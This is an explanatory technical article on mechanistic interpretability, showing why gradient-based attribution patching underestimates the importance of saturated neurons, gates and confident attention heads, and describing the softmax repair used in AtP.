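# Why correctly functioning components look unimportant to local sensitivity methods

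## What do gradients and interventions measure about a component?

Local sensitivity methods estimate how much one part of a neural network matters to the network's output. They compute the gradient of a number that represents the output with respect to that part, and treat the result as a sign of importance. The gradient is the change in the output per unit of change in the part, for very small changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, use these methods heavily because gradients take little compute. The alternative is to intervene, which means changing the part, running the network again and observing the output. Gradients and interventions often agree, but a part that does its job with full certainty can have a gradient close to zero even though removing it would change the output completely.

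A *component* is a part of a model, which may be a single neuron, an attention head or a vector inside a head. Its *activation* is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

### Inside a transformer

The standard architecture for language models is the transformer. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a prediction of what comes next. The model first converts each token into a vector, the token's embedding. A stack of layers then updates that vector. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write one layer's update, leaving out some details, as a sum:

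new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the *residual stream* and note that it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A component in an early layer can therefore affect the final output by many routes, either directly, as one term in the sum, or through any later component that takes the sum as its input.

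Attention heads move information from one token position to another. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe the query as the kind of information needed at the current position, the key as a label for the information a position holds, and the value as that information itself. The head multiplies the current query by each key, entry by entry, and sums the products to get one *attention score* per position. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. This gives positive *attention weights* that sum to one and determine how much of each position's value the head copies. (Beckmann and Queloz call these weights "attention scores".) In their example, "A scared, winged creature", a head at "creature"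 might put most of its weight on the two adjectives, and the copied content then makes "fly" more likely than "stroll" as the next word.

The feed-forward part of a layer consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear activation function. A common one is the ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and zero otherwise. After the last layer, a linear step turns the residual stream into *logits*, one raw score for each possible next token, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

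### Replacing an activation

Measuring what a component contributes requires a behaviour and a single number, the *metric*, that represents it. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the language model GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". The metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A probability or a loss would also work, but the logit difference conveniently excludes the effect of a component that merely favours names over other words, because such a component raises both logits equally.

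The sentence above is the *clean prompt*, the input on which the behaviour occurs. *Activation patching* also needs a *reference prompt*, a matched input on which the behaviour does not occur. Nanda's reference prompt has "Mary gave the bag to" in the second half, so the right answer becomes "John". The experimenter first runs the model on the reference prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the clean prompt, but replace one component's activation with its saved value from the reference run, let the later layers recompute, and record the metric. They undo the replacement before repeating this with the next component.

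Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give the notation. Let M be the metric as a function of one component's activation, with the rest of the input and the computation held fixed; let a be the activation in the ordinary run and δ the change that the replacement makes. The *patch effect* is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and 1 when one head's output is replaced with its output from the reference run, that head has a patch effect of −2. The effect measured on one pair of prompts is noisy, so researchers usually average over many pairs.

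A patch effect depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching with activations from "The Louvre is in" picks out the components that handle the landmark, while patching with activations from an Italian version of the sentence picks out those that handle the language. A component whose activation is the same on both prompts has δ = 0 and so no patch effect, no matter how much the model's output depends on it.

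*Ablation* is a blunter intervention that replaces a component's activation with zero, its average over a dataset, or a value from some other input. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning as an activation. They generally prefer using matched prompts to either, partly because ablation is more likely to push the network into states it never reaches in ordinary use.

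Patching can also run in either direction. Putting reference values into the clean run ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and putting clean values into the reference run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating these as the same experiment run backwards. In their hypothetical example, a model uses two components to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". The reference prompt consists of random words. Noising either component breaks the completion, but only denoising the neuron restores it, because the head's copy of "Nobel" has no effect without "Peace". When two components are redundant, so that each is enough alone, noising just one leaves the behaviour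 intact, and denoising either one restores it.

### The linear estimate

*Attribution patching* skips the rerun. It takes the gradient of the metric at the present activation and multiplies it by the change:

estimated Δ = ∇M(a) · δ

When the activation is a single number, the gradient estimate of the change in M is the slope at a times δ. For a vector, it is the sum of these products over the entries. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats M as a straight line from a to a + δ, so the estimate is wrong to the extent that M bends between those points.

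The gradient is taken in the run that receives the replacement values, so it depends on the direction of patching. Nanda put clean values into the reference run and took the gradient there. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) puts reference values into the clean run, so its gradient is taken while the model is performing the behaviour.

An older score, *gradient times input*, is the special case where the replacement value is zero. Then δ = −a, and the estimated change is −∇M(a) · a. Without the minus sign, this is the gradient times the activation, which estimates how much the metric would fall if the component were set to zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) made this connection in *Not Just a Black Box* for the inputs of image models, where the score was used to sharpen heatmaps.

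How the estimate differs from the real thing is easiest to see in an identity that Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, state for single numbers:

M(a) − M(0) = a × (average slope of M between 0 and a)

The left side is the exact effect of removal. Gradient times input has the same form, except that it uses the slope at a in place of the average slope on the way there. In a linear model the two slopes are equal and the estimate is exact. (Averaging the gradient along a path is also the idea behind integrated gradients, the best-known remedy.)

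### Why anyone settles for an estimate

Researchers use attribution patching instead of activation patching because it takes less computation. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass, one full run of the model, for every component on every pair of prompts. Attribution patching needs two forward passes to collect the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass, the standard procedure for computing gradients. These three passes cover all the components at once. Each component then needs only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

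Nanda calculated how much compute activation patching and attribution patching need for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching estimates the same effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, some 30,000 times less. Patching every neuron is impractical in a large model. For DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt. At a hundred forward passes a second, patching them all for a single pair of prompts would take about ten months.

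Few of the method's users treat its estimates as final. Kramár and colleagues rank components by estimated effect and then measure the top ones exactly. Nanda presents the technique as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests. This approach is sensible, and exact measurement will correct the estimate when an idle component looks important. But an important component that looks idle will be far down the list, so nobody will measure it. Nanda notes that these *false negatives* matter much more for a screening method than false positives do.

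Safety researchers also use estimated effects to choose which components to test. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the internal causes of misaligned answers in models at OpenAI. They searched about two million "latents", directions in the model's activations that an auxiliary network had learned to pick out. This was too many to run a forward pass for each, so they estimated the effect of setting each latent to its average value. They kept the hundred latents whose estimates most distinguished misaligned answers from acceptable ones, and tested those by amplifying or suppressing them. Many steered the model towards or away from misalignment, more than among a hundred latents chosen by difference in activation alone. This is decent evidence that a high estimate is informative about a latent's effect,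 but they didn't test the latents with low estimates, so the result doesn't show whether those matter too.

Newer methods still face this trade-off. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), which covers models of up to 32 billion parameters, starts from the same problem. The quick estimates can be far off, and checking every one takes as much computation as the exact method.

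### Three questions about importance

People may judge a component's importance by how the output responds to a small change in the component, what happens if the component is removed, or how much credit it deserves for the output.

Sensitivity and removal can rank components in opposite orders even when the function is linear. Ancona and colleagues give the example of an investor whose capital in ten years will be C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would earn more in the second. But 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars come from the first investment, and removing it would lose that amount. The gradient is therefore useful for deciding what to change but poor for explaining the result. Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly say that, in language models, the gradient is suited to finding what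 could most strongly cause an answer, while the gradient multiplied by the component's difference from its average is better suited to finding what did cause it.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require the credit given to each input to add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at a baseline, an input that represents the absence of whatever is being credited. Removal effects need not add up in this way. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two numbers. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both, the output is 1. Setting either number to zero reduces the output to 0, so each has a removal effect of 1, and the two effects add up to twice the output. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the number that limits the output, while a rule from the economics of cost sharing gives each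 number half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. Further measurement would not settle the choice, because the function is already fully known.

Activation patching measures how the output changes when a component's activation is removed and replaced with its activation on a chosen reference prompt. Attribution patching estimates the same change using only the output's sensitivity to the activation at a single point.

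A component's gradient and the effect of intervening on it can differ greatly, even for a function as simple as min(1, x), which Sundararajan and colleagues build as a miniature network with a single ReLU. The output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, moving x up or down by a tenth leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The patch effect is therefore −1, the whole of the output, while the gradient-based estimate of it is 0.

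The effect of removing x equals the average slope between 0 and 2 multiplied by the distance. The slope is 1 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, so the average is ½ and the effect is 2 × ½ = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is 0 because it reflects only the slope at that point, so it misses this effect entirely. If x instead increases from 0 to 2, the slope at the starting point is 1, which gives an estimated change of 2. That is twice the true change, but it would not lead anyone to conclude that x does not matter.

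## Why can a component that decides the output have a gradient near zero?

Removing a component moves its activation far from the point where the gradient was taken, and the slope of the metric can change a lot along the way. This change in slope, called curvature, accounts for all of the error in the linear estimate.

### The expansion

Zhang and Wang make the curvature explicit by adding a term to the linear estimate:

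Δ = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the entries of the activation, and δᵀHδ is the curvature in the direction of the patch times the square of the patch's length. If the activation is a single number, the middle term is ½M″(a)δ², where M″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For a smooth metric, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6 in size, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and L is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian varies between a and a + δ.

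Halving δ halves the first term, quarters the second and cuts the bound on the remainder to an eighth. Unless the first term is exactly zero, it therefore dominates when δ is small enough, and the gradient is a good guide to the effect. But researchers can't choose a small δ, because its size is set by the two prompts or by the distance from the activation to zero.

The expansion is least useful when the metric is flat at the starting point a and steep further on. The first two terms use only derivatives at a, and in a flat region both the slope and the curvature are close to zero. Almost the whole effect is then in the remainder, which local methods leave out. For min(1, x) at x = 2, both terms are exactly 0, so the remainder is the entire effect of removing x.

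The flat stretch can lie outside the component, because M includes everything between the component and the output. By the chain rule, the slope of M along any one route is the product of the slopes of the steps on that route, so a single step with a slope near zero can bring the product near zero even if the other steps are steep. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of neurons' own activation functions with the curvature of the metric in three model families and found almost no correlation (0.04). Checking whether a neuron is on a flat part of its own activation function is therefore a poor way to predict how far off its estimate will be.

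### A worked example

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any score z into a number between 0 and 1. Its slope is σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)), which peaks at 0.25 when z = 0 and shrinks towards zero on both sides. Suppose the metric is σ(z), the score is now 6, and one component contributes 8 points to it, so removing that component lowers the score to −2.

| Starting score | Move | Output before and after | Slope at start | Linear estimate | True change |
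|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −8 | 0.9975 → 0.1192 | 0.0025 | −0.020 | −0.878 |
| 0 | −8 | 0.5000 → 0.0003 | 0.2500 | −2.000 | −0.500 |
| −2 | +8 | 0.1192 → 0.9975 | 0.1050 | +0.840 | +0.878 |

In the first row the component decides the output, but the estimate of its effect is about 45 times too small. At a score of 6 the sigmoid is *saturated*, meaning it is in a flat region where small changes in its input barely change its output. The gradient there is accurate for small changes. Lowering the score by 0.1 changes the output by less than 0.0003.

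If the same move starts from a score of 0, where the output is 0.5, the linear estimate is too large instead of too small. The sigmoid is steepest at that point and levels off as the score falls, but the estimate assumes the slope stays constant. It predicts a change of −2, which is four times the actual change and would take the output to −1.5, even though a sigmoid's output can't go below 0.

The third row reverses the first patch, and its estimate is within 5% of the true change. This is partly luck, because a move of +16 would double the estimate to 1.68 while the true change would hardly grow. Still, the choice of run in which to take the gradient matters a lot, because the estimate for the same component can be nearly right from the run where the behaviour is absent and almost zero from the run where it is present.

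More terms of the expansion do not rescue the first row. With the second-order term the estimate becomes −0.098, still nine times too small. The third, fourth and fifth terms bring it to −0.31, −0.71 and −1.34, so the sum passes the true value and keeps going. The full infinite series has no answer to give either, because from a score of 6 it converges only for moves shorter than about 6.8. In the second row the curvature at the starting point is exactly zero, so the second-order term changes nothing at all. Language models can behave in the same way: when Zhang and Wang added the second-order term to estimates for the 410-million-parameter model Pythia, on the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, the average error on the five most important heads rose from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. (On most other tasks the correction helped.)

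### Units held at zero

A ReLU's slope is exactly zero for every negative input, which matters for components whose job is to keep something switched off.

Suppose a neuron raises the logit of a wrong answer, and another component suppresses that neuron. Let the neuron's output be u = ReLU(3 − 5s), where s is the suppressor's activation, and let the metric be 4 − u. With s = 1, the neuron's input is −2, its output is 0 and the metric is 4. Without the suppressor (s = 0), the neuron's output is 3 and the metric falls to 1, so the suppressor has a patch effect of −3. Its gradient at s = 1 is 0, because a small change in s leaves the neuron's input negative and its output at 0.

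If we weaken the suppressor to s = 0.5, the neuron's output is 0.5, the metric is 3.5, and the gradient with respect to s is 5. The linear estimate for removing the suppressor is then −2.5, which is exact. The estimate grows in magnitude as s rises to 0.6, where the neuron shuts off completely. It then drops to zero, even though the suppressor now works fully.

The suppressed neuron's own score depends on the method. Its activation is 0, so gradient times input gives it a score of 0 whatever its gradient. This correctly estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero, which would change nothing. Attribution patching can do better if the neuron is active on the reference prompt. If its reference value is 3, the change is 3, the gradient of the metric with respect to the neuron's output is −1, and the estimate of −3 is correct. If the researcher instead patches the neuron's input, before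 the ReLU, the estimate is 0 again. Neither estimate attributes any of the effect to the suppressor. Many language models use smoother activation functions, such as GELU, whose slope at large negative inputs is close to zero instead of exactly zero, so the problem is much the same.

Shrikumar and colleagues pointed this out in 2016 when they introduced DeepLIFT, a method for scoring the inputs of a network. In their example, a small network with two inputs at −1 has an output of 0.1, and both inputs have zero gradient because the ReLU between them and the output is off. If the inputs were zero, the ReLU's activation would be 2 and the output would be 0.5. The two inputs have therefore lowered the output by 0.4 by switching the ReLU off, but their gradients don't reflect this. They noted the same problem in the gates of recurrent networks, an older architecture for text and other sequences.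 A gate is a sigmoid or tanh unit that controls what the network keeps in memory. Its gradient is almost zero when it is fully open or fully closed, even though that is when it has the most definite effect on memory.

### Why multiplying by the activation does not help

Gradient times input takes account of how large the activation is, but a slope of zero still gives a score of zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, a revised account of DeepLIFT, gave an example that amounts to min(1, x) with x as the sum of two inputs. With both inputs at 1, each scores 0, although setting both to zero would take the output from 1 to 0. (Setting only one of them to zero would change nothing, since the other is enough alone, so single ablations fail here too.)

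Their other example is a single ReLU that outputs 0 until its input x exceeds 10. At x = 9.99, the output and gradient times input are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the slope is now 1, so gradient times input is 10.01, about a thousand times the output. As in the sigmoid's second row, gradient times input extends the straight line through a region where the function is flat.

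DeepLIFT compares each unit's state on the actual input with its state on a reference input. In place of the slope, it uses the change in the unit's output divided by the change in the unit's input. In the last example this ratio is 0.01/10.01, and multiplying it by the input gives the actual output, 0.01. Because the ratio measures the change between two states, it can be large where the slope is zero.

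In their first paper, Shrikumar and colleagues also tested DeepLIFT on a network that had learned to recognise 200-letter DNA sequences containing two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In one sequence they plotted, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, while gradient times input missed GATA. This shows that gradient times input can overlook something the task requires. It is weaker evidence that flat hidden units were the cause, because the network used a variant of the ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs, so its units may not have been flat when off.

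### Saturation in trained networks

These examples are all tiny networks built for illustration. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an early version of their work on integrated gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) were the first to examine directly how common saturation is in a large trained network. They used Inception, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They scaled thirty random photographs from black to full brightness and recorded the score of the class that the network chose for each photograph at full brightness.

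For every photograph the curve rose and then flattened, and for most of them it was already flat at about 20% brightness. The final softmax, which squeezes its outputs into the range from 0 to 1, doesn't alone explain this, because the raw scores before the softmax also flattened, as did the curves for photographs with final scores well below 1. Activations in the intermediate layers flattened too. In the deepest Inception layer, which has 50,176 neurons, the activations beyond 60% brightness pointed in almost the same direction as at full brightness (a cosine distance below 0.01, where 0 means an identical direction).

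By the chain rule, the slope of such a curve at full brightness equals the sum of gradient times input over all the pixels. If the curve is flat there, the pixels' scores add up to almost zero, even if the output they are supposed to explain is 0.99.

In one photograph, which Inception labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so those pixels were not necessary for the classification. They also found flattening in other kinds of network, though sometimes less of it. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target, only about the last tenth of the path was flat. In a recurrent language model, they scaled the vectors of the preceding words instead of pixels, and nearly all the curves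 were flat by the end. When that model predicted "than" after "the shareholders claimed more", with a probability of 0.53, the gradient gave "more" a score of −0.0009, whereas accumulating the gradient along the path gave it 0.66.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on 2,500 images in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. Along a path starting from a blank image, the raw score for the correct class had made 90% of its rise after 28% of the path in a later version of Inception, 38% in ResNet-50 and 49% in VGG-19. However, the gradient's overall size stayed well above zero where the score was flat. The score is flat whenever the gradient has no net effect in the direction of the path, which can happen when individual pixels have sizeable gradients whose effects cancel out. For a component with many entries, then, a linear estimate near zero does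 not always mean a gradient near zero.

Removing a single component is a much smaller change than fading out a whole photograph, so this result may not fully carry over. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) ablated individual filters in Inception, where a filter is a group of neurons that look for the same pattern in different places. Across 100 images, the drops in the raw score of the predicted class had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation, compared with 0.79 for the paper's own path-based method. The paper attributes the high correlation to the test, since removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient with a larger step. But attribution patching is meant to estimate exactly this effect of removing one component at a time, so for that purpose the result is evidence for using the gradient. It suggests that in a network where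 thousands of filters each contribute a little, most single removals are small enough for a linear approximation to predict their effects. The approximation is less reliable for components that carry a large share of the decision.

A connection between two components of a language model can have a near-zero gradient at both the clean and the reference value. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) followed one such connection in a GPT-2 model as they moved its activation in a straight line from the clean value to the reference value. The gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path and moved away from zero only in between. Taking the gradient in the other run does not help with such a connection, because the gradient is near zero there too. They plotted only one connection, at a handful of points, so the result shows that the pattern occurs but not how common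 it is.

### Why training leads to flat regions

Saturation can stall training because a flat function passes back little gradient to learn from. To explain why Inception nevertheless has so much saturation, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that important features have substantial gradients early in training and saturate only once the network has learned them, when its inputs lie far from the boundary between one answer and another. They didn't test this, but later work on training supports parts of it.

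One reason is that the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, never quite reaches zero, so a larger score always lowers it. In the sigmoid example, doubling the score from 6 to 12 leaves the answer the same but cuts the loss from 0.0025 to 0.000006. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in small networks learning arithmetic with remainders. Once a network got every training example right, its updates mostly scaled up the logits, which lowered the loss without changing any prediction. Eventually the logits were so far apart that the computer's rounding made the gradient for the correct answers exactly zero, and learning stopped. These networks were trained without weight decay, the usual practice of shrinking weights a little at every step. Language models also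 never get every next word right, so the same process can apply at most to the predictions they already get right.

The weights of real language models do grow, however. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) examined 104 checkpoints from the training of T5, a transformer with 220 million parameters, and found that the overall size of its weights grew with the square root of the number of training steps. The paper also proves that if all the weights of a network keep growing at the same rate, the network approaches a saturated version in which smooth functions have become abrupt switches. For example, if a weight produces a score of 3, the slope of the sigmoid is 0.045. Doubling the weight raises the score to 6 and reduces the slope to 0.0025.

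To test how close real models were to saturation, Merrill and colleagues multiplied all the weights by 1,000 and compared the internal representations before and after. In the last layer of two transformers, T5 and XLNet, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9, where 1 would mean full saturation. RoBERTa reached 0.65 in its last layer and 0.94 in the one before, while BERT, which has nearly the same design but was trained for less time, scored lower. Untrained models scored close to 0, except for T5. In preliminary tests, weight decay at ordinary strengths did not stop the weights from growing, but strong enough weight decay did. The experiment measured representations, not gradients, and the models are now old and small. The results also don't imply that every part of a transformer goes flat. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU neuron makes its slope steeper when it is on and leaves it at zero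 when it is off. The clearest flattening is in the attention heads, where larger scores push the softmax towards putting all its attention weight on a single position.

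## What happens when an attention head is certain where to look?

When an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one position, small changes in its attention scores barely change the weights. Every score then has a gradient close to zero, including the score that put the weight there.

### The gradient of an attention score

For one head at one position in the text, let z_k be the attention score for position k, and let s_k be the attention weight that the softmax computes for position k from the scores. Let g_k be the gradient of the metric with respect to s_k, which is how fast the metric rises as s_k increases and the other weights stay the same.

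Changing one score moves every weight, because the weights have to sum to one. Differentiating the softmax gives

∂s_j/∂z_j = s_j(1 − s_j), and ∂s_k/∂z_j = −s_j s_k for every other position k

Raising z_j therefore adds weight to position j and takes it from the other positions in proportion to what they have. By the chain rule, the gradient of the metric is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by its g:

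∂M/∂z_j = s_j(1 − s_j)g_j − Σ_{k≠j} s_j s_k g_k = s_j(g_j − Σ_k s_k g_k)

The last sum includes position j, so it is the attention-weighted average of all the g's. A score has a large gradient only if its position already has a good share of the weight and adding weight there would have a different effect from adding it at the average position. As s_j approaches 1, position j makes up almost the whole average, so the bracket shrinks to zero. The scores for the other positions also have small gradients, because their small weights multiply the bracket. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent formula and uses it for a different case, in which several positions with similar content share the weight.

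If only one score changes, the softmax reduces to a function from the previous section. With C as the logarithm of Σ_{k≠j} e^{z_k}, which stays constant, the weight on position j is

s_j = e^{z_j} / (e^{z_j} + e^C) = σ(z_j − C)

As Kramár and colleagues point out, varying a single key turns the softmax into a sigmoid, which is flat at both ends.

Suppose there are three positions with weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and g is 1 for the first and 0 for the others, so the metric depends only on the first position's weight. The weighted average of the g's is 0.98, and the gradient for the top score is 0.98 × (1 − 0.98) = 0.0196. Now suppose a patch lowers that score by 10. Before the patch, the first position has 49 times as much weight as the other two together. The patch divides this ratio by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so the first position's weight drops to about 0.002. The metric falls by about 0.98,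 but the linear estimate is a fall of only 0.196.

The same drop of 10 gives very different errors from other starting weights:

| Weight before the patch | Gradient | Linear estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −2.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | −0.196 | −0.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.010 | −0.96 |

The patch removes nearly all of the weight in every row, so the true change is roughly −s_j, while the estimate is −10 × s_j(1 − s_j). The ratio of the estimate to the true change is about 10 × (1 − s_j), which equals 1 at a weight of 0.9 and falls towards zero as the head becomes more certain. In the last two rows, the patch reduces the weight by about the same amount, but the estimate is twenty times smaller for the more certain head. A ranking by estimated effect would put that head far below the other one, and also below a head that splits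 its attention evenly, where the true change is only half as large.

### Queries and keys, but not values

A researcher who patches attention heads usually replaces a query, a key or a value, and the softmax affects these three differently.

Replacing the query at one position changes all of the head's scores there, since each score is the product of that query with a key. The linear estimate multiplies the change in each score by that score's gradient and adds the results. If the head is certain, all of those gradients are small, and so is the sum. Replacing the key at a position changes one score at each position that can attend to it. The estimate then sums over those positions, and each term again contains a softmax gradient.

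Values don't pass through the softmax, so replacing the value v_j with v_j + δ changes the head's output by exactly s_j × δ, however large δ is. The linear estimate is therefore exact up to the head's output, and any error comes from later parts of the network. Certainty helps here, because a position with a weight of 0.98 passes on 98% of the gradient. A value at a position with almost no weight gets a low estimate, which is correct because replacing it has little effect.

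Suppose that in the sentence about John and Mary, a head at the final "to" puts nearly all of its attention weight on "Mary" and copies the name. The estimate for the value at "Mary" is then about the right size. The query at "to" and the key at "Mary" make the head copy this name rather than the other one, but their estimates are close to zero. The estimates would correctly show that the head copies a name, but would show almost nothing about how the model selects it.

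### Measured effects in Pythia

Kramár and colleagues were the first to systematically compare attribution patching with measured patch effects. They used four models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated the query, key, value and output of every head at every token position as separate components. Their metric was the loss on the next token of the clean prompt.

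Most of the tests used a single pair of prompts. In one pair, the clean prompt was "City: Barcelona, Country:", split over two lines, and the reference prompt named Beijing instead, which changed the answer from Spain to China. In another, the clean prompt began "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and in the reference prompt Ashley gave the drink, which made "Michael" the right answer. A third pair was two unrelated passages of ordinary text. The researchers also averaged effects over 120 variations of the bar sentence, made from six names.

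The comparison took a lot of compute because it required measuring the true effect of every component. The 12-billion-parameter model has 1,440 heads, so there are 86,400 attention components to patch for the 15-token sentence about the bar.

For the Barcelona prompt in the largest model, many attention components with large measured effects ranked far down the list by estimated effect. These were mostly queries and keys. Patching many of the underestimated queries and keys also changed at least one attention weight by a large amount, as we would expect if saturation caused the underestimates.

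By itself, this is only suggestive, because a query or key that moves the attention a lot will tend to have a large effect, and any method that makes mistakes will make some of them on components with large effects. The repair is better evidence because it changes only how the estimate treats the softmax. It moved many of the underestimated queries and keys up to about where they belonged, so the linear treatment of the softmax must have caused those underestimates.

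Researchers use the estimates to decide which components to measure, so Kramár and colleagues also counted the forward passes needed to find the K components with the largest true effects. They went down each estimated ranking, measuring one component per pass, until they had found all K. A perfect ranking takes K passes. With an imperfect one, a single bad false negative can account for most of the passes. If nine of the top ten components are near the start of the list but the tenth is in place 5,000, finding all ten takes 5,000 passes.

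By this standard, plain attribution patching was already better than the other methods tested, such as measuring components in random order, or patching many at once and then searching the groups with large effects. With the softmax fix, finding the top attention components took even less compute. A test that required finding only 90% of the top components, instead of all of them, showed that the remaining false negatives were a small minority. The method did only somewhat worse on the two unrelated passages, so its success does not seem to depend on closely matched prompts.

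Attention saturation does cause false negatives, but attribution patching is still useful for finding important heads. The evidence for this comes from only one family of models and a handful of prompts, and it covers only how the components rank. Kramár and colleagues did not report how close the estimated effect sizes were to the true ones, so we can't tell from their study whether attribution patching underestimates the effect of a typical saturated query by a factor of two or two hundred.

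### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the softmax exactly, which takes little compute. They use the gradient only for the rest of the network after it, where an exact calculation would take more.

For a query, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the reference prompt and save its queries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, save the keys and attention weights, and use a backward pass to get g, the gradient of the metric with respect to each attention weight.
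3. Combine the reference query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the weights s′ that the head would have after the patch.
4. Estimate the effect as Σ_k (s′_k − s_k) g_k.

In the example with three positions, the weights change from 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to about 0.002, 0.499 and 0.499. Multiplying these changes by 1, 0 and 0 and adding the results gives about −0.98. This estimate is exact, apart from rounding, because the example's metric is a linear function of the weights.

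The calculation for keys is the same with the roles reversed. The researcher combines the reference key with the clean queries, recomputes the weights for every position that can attend to that key, and adds up the results. A prompt of T tokens has T keys, each key can affect up to T queries, and each query has up to T weights to recompute, so the work grows with T³ if done naively.

The sigmoid provides a shortcut. When only the score for position t changes, the other positions keep their weights in the same proportions to one another, so the new weight on t determines all the rest. That weight is

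s′_t = σ(log(s_t / (1 − s_t)) + Δz_t)

where Δz_t is the change in the score. The estimated effect through one query then simplifies to

(s′_t − s_t) / (1 − s_t) × (g_t − Σ_k s_k g_k)

The second factor is the bracket from the softmax gradient. Plain attribution patching multiplies this bracket by s_t × Δz_t, and the repair replaces that product with a factor based on the actual change in the weight. In the example, the bracket is 0.02, so the plain method gives 0.02 × −9.8 = −0.196, while the repair gives 0.02 × −48.9 = −0.98. With this shortcut, computation grows only with T², as in ordinary attention. When s_t is very close to 1, a computer may round 1 − s_t to zero, so the published algorithm works with logarithms.

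Applying the softmax repair to all the queries and keys in a model takes less compute than two forward passes, so the repaired version needs less than twice the compute of plain attribution patching. The full method, AtP*, adds a second repair for positive and negative effects that cancel, but on the Barcelona prompt the softmax repair accounted for most of the improvement in attention components. Kramár and colleagues recommend the softmax repair alone for attention components averaged over many prompts.

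### What the repair leaves uncorrected

The repair computes the change in the attention weights exactly, but still multiplies it by a gradient taken in the clean run. If a later part of the network is saturated, that gradient is close to zero, and so is the estimate. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the network after the patched component, and they argue that fixes of this kind are therefore incomplete. The argument is right in principle, but they didn't test it on AtP*, because they patched whole heads and neurons instead of separate queries and keys. Their measurements of local curvature were also made on neurons. How much error remains in a query's estimate after the repair is still an open question.

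The repair applies only when the researcher patches a query or key directly. The estimate for an earlier component, such as a head whose output helps form a later head's query, still comes from the ordinary backward pass. That pass goes through the later head's softmax, where the gradient is multiplied by the same tiny slope. If the earlier head matters mainly because it affects where the later head attends, its estimate can be close to zero even though the estimate for the later head's query is now good.

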